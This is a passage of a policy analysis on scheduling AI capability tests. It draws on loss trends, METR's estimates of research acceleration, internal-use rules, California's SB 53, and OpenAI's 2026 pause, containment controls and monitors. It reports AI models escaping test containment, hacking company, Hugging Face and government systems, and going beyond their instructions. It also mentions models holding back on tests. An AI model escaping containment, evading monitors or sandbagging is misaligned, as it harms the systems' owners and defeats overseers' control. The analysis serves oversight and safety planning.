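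In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

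Loss and dangerous capability can move quite differently, so it would be a mistake to put that factor of seven into the worked example. With tests four months apart, doing so would lower the alert threshold to tasks of about 28 seconds.

### Why loss is not dangerous capability

Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage adds. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

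Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reasoning models arrived during that time. A developer that scheduled its tests by loss would have seen little reason to run them.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress such a schedule would miss. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same share applied to the worked example, a year with no change in loss would still add about 1.6 doublings of task length, more than the developer allows between tests. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries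 over to the leading closed models.

The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss fell much faster but the ECI and METR's own capability index showed no break at the same point, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Three METR researchers hypothesized in December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. This would allow benchmark scores to rise while loss barely moves, or loss to fall without an equal change in scores.

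The break in loss may not be a sign of automated research either. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Anthropic's loss curve fits this explanation fairly well. Its decline also seems to have sped up in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and Techkoll reports METR's view that OpenAI's flat stretch before the break may explain part of the difference. If gw is right, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has caught up, whereas it could continue or speed up if AI is doing the research.

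Measurement problems add to the doubt. Mowshowitz notes that models that split text into tokens differently get different scores, and OpenAI concedes that its test dataset is small. The dataset is also OpenAI's own code, which is an odd basis for judging risks such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

Loss is still worth watching, because developers can measure it weeks or months before they have a finished model to test. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to bring the next full test forward, although it doesn't measure how much capability has changed.

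### How fast capability is rising

Task length is a more suitable measure for the worked example. METR originally estimated that the length of task models can complete doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's early 2026 update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, which is growth of about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The example's four-month doubling time is close to this recent trend, and the speed-ups in the first table would add to it.

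These measurements have become very uncertain for the most capable models. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, which is about 13 months of progress at the recent pace and almost all of the example's safety buffer.

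Acceleration also varies with the kind of task. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found that progress on three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, fit a single straight line. Models got only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Progress on a dangerous skill could follow either pattern, so a developer should estimate the pace for each danger separately instead of relying on a general index.

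The closest look at a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimates that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

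That interval is wide for a test schedule. If the pace in the worked example rose 1.5-fold, the developer would have to test every two months, and if it rose 2.8-fold, about every four days.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

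One of METR's firmer conclusions concerns inputs: faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A developer that timed its tests by training compute would therefore have kept to its old schedule while progress roughly doubled in pace. The missing input is presumably research labour, much of it now done by AI. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, estimates that labour must have sped up far more than progress did. She reasons as follows:

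1. Capability growth comes from more training compute and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better methods need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up faster, so sustaining the pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times.

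Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but she calls that figure very uncertain, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance is the cause. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's came a year or so later. On this account each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nothing suggests a second doubling is coming.

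A company whose models are improving twice as fast has to shorten the interval between tests to match, whatever the cause. The objection matters more for next year's schedule, because the company can keep the new interval if nostalgebraist is right but would have to keep shortening it under Cotra's explanation.

### How soon a speed-up would show

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this situation. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. At the worked example's growth rates, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold.

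A developer can't safely wait through a full year of such growth, because in the worked example task length would double six times in that year instead of three. The word "expects" matters because it lets the company act on a forecast.

How early a developer could adjust depends partly on how precisely it can measure progress. Suppose each model's measured task length has a standard error of half a doubling, and progress speeds up from one doubling every four months to one every two. Task length then grows by an extra quarter of a doubling a month compared with the old trend. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 0.7 doublings, so a developer that compared only two models would need nearly six months before the extra growth reached twice that error. More models and more precise tests would shorten the wait, and scores as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus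 4.6 would lengthen it.

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how unclear early signs of faster progress can be. The company fitted one trend to AECI scores before a chosen break and another after it. The speedup was 1.86-fold with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold with the break at Opus 4.6. In the worked example, the first figure would mean testing roughly every five weeks, and the second would leave no workable interval.

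Mythos Preview was also about 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of roughly five months. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the same line, though it was not Anthropic's most capable model. There were too few models to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026) later found in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's longer series also fits a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. A jump uses its allowance in the sum only once, while a steeper slope adds to the growth terms in every later interval.

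The public signals so far have come slowly:

| Signal | When the change began, or the date of the models | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trend for Claude Mythos Preview | October 2025, by METR's dating | April 2026 | 6 months |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months |
| OpenAI's loss record | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 months |
| METR's review of Anthropic's July models | July 2026 | November 2026 | Almost 4 months |

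The companies could see their own figures sooner, and analysis and publication account for much of each delay. But outsiders judging a test schedule have to rely on these dates. At twice the original pace, even the shortest delay in the table spans two doublings.

To make such judgements comparable between companies, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that an auditor quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and then determine whether a model breaks it. They mean this as a common minimum, and companies could set stricter thresholds.

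Someone still has to choose how large a speed-up must be, and how long it must last, to count as a break. Suppose a regulator set the threshold at five times the baseline rate for at least three months. That would filter out most noise, but in the worked example it would allow 3.75 doublings, nearly the whole buffer, before anyone acted. It would also miss a twofold speed-up, however long it lasted. Such a rule might suit a regulator deciding when to intervene, but a developer would need a much more sensitive one for its own test schedule.

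Measures of research activity can change before capability trends do, but they are hard to interpret. METR's *Notes* include an estimate by Thomas Kwa based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, but far less than eight times. In July 2026 METR also noted that benchmarks of AI research often lack a good human baseline and may not resemble work at the leading companies, and that experiments on researchers' productivity are very difficult to run accurately.

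### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

This is hard to judge in practice. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from its models automating research as very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that by August, Anthropic held its rating of "low" with noticeably less conviction because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the research was yet going twice as fast as it would without AI.

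METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads the evidence as showing that it already had.

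METR and Anthropic roughly agreed on how dangerous the July models were but disagreed on whether the alarm should have gone off, which is the more important question for periodic testing. If METR is right, Anthropic lost some of the time that the alarm was meant to provide. The case also suggests that a threshold of exactly double the old pace is hard to use as an alarm, because an estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with a pace either below or above it.

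### Choosing an interval while the pace is uncertain

A developer in this position should plan for the faster pace, not the average. Suppose it thinks the pace is equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same. Planning for 1.5 times the old pace gives a two-month interval. If the pace has in fact doubled, growth over the interval and the response comes to 2 doublings instead of the 1.5 allowed, and the extra half doubling uses up half of the allowance for a jump. A one-month interval would be safe in both cases, and if the pace hasn't changed, the only downside is some unnecessary tests.

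It also makes sense to require less evidence for shortening the interval between tests than for lengthening it again. A sharp fall in loss, one model well above the trend, or staff reports of a large speed-up could each justify halving the interval provisionally. The developer could return to the old schedule after several models in a row score on the old trend.

Monthly full tests may be impossible, particularly in biology. The developer's remaining option is then to limit growth in effective compute. The worked example allows for 1.5 doublings, or about a threefold increase. If the developer keeps growth within that limit from the start of one test until it has acted on the result of the next, its models stay within the buffer, however fast progress would otherwise have been.

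Such a cap has to cover everything that makes models better, including methods that AI systems discover. The full effect of a new method may not be clear until someone has trained a model with it, so the developer would have to pause well short of the cap to measure what it has built.

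## Internal use and monitoring between tests

Holding back a release protects only against misuse by customers, so a full test just before release can come too late for other dangers.

| Danger | Can begin when | Does holding back the release prevent it? | What must be ready by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | The developer releases the model | Yes | Limits on what customers can do |
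| Misuse by staff, or harmful actions by the model while staff use it | Staff get access | No | Access limits and monitoring |
| Theft of the weights | Training produces a capable copy | No | Security for the weights |
| Harmful actions during training or testing | The model first gets tools | No | Containment and monitoring |

A late test also uses up part of the safety buffer. Suppose the developer in the worked example tests each model three months after staff start using it. By then, staff may be using a successor with three months' more progress, which is 0.75 doublings of task length. To cover dangers from internal use, the developer has to increase the buffer from 4 doublings to 4.75, which lowers the alert threshold from 4 hours to about 2.4.

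In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, a research model that the company did not plan to release was responsible for most of this activity. A rule requiring a full test before release would not have applied to that model.

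The harm arose from the test itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full hacking ability. Meta disclosed a similar problem, in which a model in development hacked another organisation's system while an outside company was testing the model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A developer that tests more often will also run capable models with weak safeguards more often, so its containment has to be strong enough for whatever ability the test might reveal, which may be well above the level measured in the last test.

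### Rules for models that only staff use

Google times its full assessment to a model's first external release. It also examines some versions during development, but its framework sets no deadline for testing a model that only staff use. For the critical levels that concern AI research, Google requires safeguards on "high-risk internal deployment", but only once an assessment indicates that the model has reached the level. Because the full assessment may not come until the external release, Google could use a model heavily for AI research for months before that assessment. During that time, the main protection against missing the level would be Google's own measurements of how much the model speeds up researchers.

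Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start at the determination, even if staff began using the model earlier, and the rule does not limit how long Anthropic can take to make that determination. If staff start using a model on 1 June and Anthropic makes the determination on 15 July, the analysis is due by 14 August, more than ten weeks after staff began. The rule does not require them to stop using the model in the meantime.

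Anthropic's policy provides some accountability afterwards. In its next Risk Report, the company must explain how it decided to deploy such models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. The reports must also cover any internal model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI describes a required review before staff use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company's November document requires a model and its safeguards to pass one safety review before the model moves from research to staff use and another before release. For the first review, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. 日本時事新聞 reports that one test replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave.

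The timing makes sense because the model gains access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code when staff use it. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework was less demanding at this stage. OpenAI could not deploy a model that reached the "High" level until it had reduced the risks enough, but only models at the "Critical" level required safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them.

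Even OpenAI's review comes after most of the training. The company gives several reasons for keeping strict controls on research: the models have not finished their safety training, they take many actions that nobody checks individually, and researchers sometimes use far bigger set-ups than customers do. In one project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on a single mathematics problem. A capability test of one agent might be a poor measure of what such a group can do.

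### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

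The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so giving it to staff does not trigger this report. The law also lets each large developer decide what counts as a substantial modification, provided its published safety framework describes how it decides. Outsiders therefore have the same difficulty as with Google's "material" increase in capability.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets out in writing, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment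 of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The summaries required by SB 53 give the state a regular view of models that the public may not know about. But the law requires reports of assessments and doesn't prescribe a capability test every three months, so a summary could rest on old results. The law also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outside researchers can't use them to judge a test schedule. In its compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU code, OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place" during development, which leaves the timing to the company.

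### OpenAI's autumn pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training was working on a search task. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours.

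OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of all its most capable models. It later reported that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story carried by KQED, dates the decision to Friday 25 September or just after. The two accounts could both be right if OpenAI counts from the day it stopped the first run, since it says it decided on the wider pause "subsequently". In that case, its other leading models may have kept running for about five days after the incident.

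OpenAI used the pause to investigate, and it added blocks in two independent layers. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed with internet access barred, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By November the company had described several further controls:

- Teams of its own models continually try to escape the research environment or reach the internet.
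- If a research model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and output also stops if that system becomes unavailable.

The automatic pause probably matters more than the 35-second switch, because most of the delay in September came after a person had started to review the alert, and a faster switch does not help while people are still deciding whether to use it. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious security alert within 30 minutes. If that rule covered the September alert, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier.

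Even a very recent scheduled capability test would probably not have prevented the incident. OpenAI already knew that its leading models were good at hacking, and had confirmed three weeks earlier that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to the company's report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption, about containment, was wrong, but monitoring did detect the model's access to the internet.

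Once a model has passed the critical level, its developer relies on safeguards, which can fail at any time between tests. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, proposes that the company prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The check would then be timed to when the risk begins, though OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

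### What users and staff discover

Google includes monitoring after release in its risk assessments, along with outside evaluations. The argument for this is that wide use can reveal capabilities the company missed. Suppose one person in 100,000 would find a way to get a dangerous capability out of a model. Fifty testers who are no better at this than ordinary users would have about a 0.05% chance of finding it, and testers a hundred times better would still have only about a 5% chance. Among a million users, about ten would find it.

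Staff who use a model internally can discover what tests missed before the public is exposed to it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. These failures involved the model's behaviour, not hidden skills, but internal use could reveal hidden skills in the same way.

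One objection is that users can find the method only after they have access to the model. If ten users find it and one is a criminal, the criminal has no reason to report it and may use it before the others report it. A staged release gives fewer people early access, but this also lowers the chance that someone finds the method. In the example, 1,000 early users have about a 1% chance of finding it, and 10,000 have about a 10% chance.

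The objection is strongest for released weights, because the developer can't restrict access to them later. With a hosted model, the developer can restrict access soon after discovering a problem. Monitoring can therefore shorten the period in which a mistake does damage, but it's a poor reason to accept a weaker test before release.

A lack of reports is only weak evidence that a test missed nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its test missed a dangerous ability, and a 30% chance that users would expose such an ability within three months. After three months without a report, the chance that the test missed one is still about 7%. The developer should therefore not delay the next test because there have been no reports, though it should test sooner if worrying reports come in.

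### Usage data, incidents and outside evaluators

A developer can also look for dangerous use that nobody reports. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for users involved in cyber attacks or biological misuse, and it can combine evidence from several accounts. A request for help with a network tool may look ordinary until it is grouped with forty related requests from linked accounts.

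Dangerous use is rare, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100 million conversations are dangerous, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be real. Developers have to pay for further checks to sort the flags. For its research models, OpenAI uses a lightweight detector on every token and passes suspicious activity to more powerful systems. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

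Incidents, including near misses, are better evidence because something has actually happened. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even if they caused no harm, and any employee can propose that the company disclose one. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, so an escape that hurts nobody may not qualify. Most of the definition requires injury, death or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

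Evidence of incidents can also reach outsiders slowly. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this when KQED published its story.

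Outside evaluators would see more if they could examine models before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin working inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This could correct a serious weakness in the usual arrangement, where the people who decide whether an incident matters are also responsible for keeping training on schedule.

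### Findings that should end the presumption

Developers cannot run a full test after every incident. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that AI agents escaped from testing environments at least 80 times, EconoTimes reports. Developers should therefore decide beforehand which findings are serious enough to end the presumption of safety before the next scheduled test. These should include the following.

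| Finding | What it undermines | What loses the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| People repeatedly get more from a model than the allowances for measurement error and elicitation permit | The test score | That model and forecasts based on it |
| The model held back during its tests | The test score | That model and others tested the same way |
| The model helps cause serious harm through a skill the tests did not cover | The choice of tests | Every model judged by those tests |
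| A model gets past containment or monitoring | The safeguards | All models behind the same controls |
| Someone steals the weights | Access limits and monitoring | The stolen weights, unless their buffer covers years of outside fine-tuning |
| Staff give a model much wider access, better tools or more computation than it had in its tests | The test conditions | The new use |
| Inputs or capabilities grow faster than forecast | The test interval | Later versions and successors |

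A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, is on the list only for some models. If a version of the model that did not refuse requests scored far below the critical level, the model's safety never depended on refusals, so jailbreaks are left off. For a model above that level, a reliable jailbreak is a failed safeguard and belongs with the containment failures.

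The worked example shows how to apply the first row. A model scored just under 4 hours, and the allowances for measurement error and elicitation raise that to about 11. The presumption stands if a user gets the model to finish one 8-hour task, but it should end if several users can reliably get it to finish 20-hour tasks. From 20 hours, a successor that gained the planned 1.5 doublings over the test interval and response time would reach about 57 hours, leaving almost no room for a jump below the critical level of 64 hours.

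When the presumption ends, the developer should restrict the affected uses until a new test covers what it has learned. The developer may also have to do more than repair the fault. For example, if a model escapes containment through a weakness that nobody expected it to find, the developer also has to find out why its tests underestimated the model.

The developer should also settle who can make this decision and what happens if they are unsure. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the right default, because work stops unless staff can show that the alert is false. For evidence that takes longer to check, such as a user's report of a new ability, a developer could give staff a week to try to reproduce the result, then restrict the model if they still don't know whether the ability is real.
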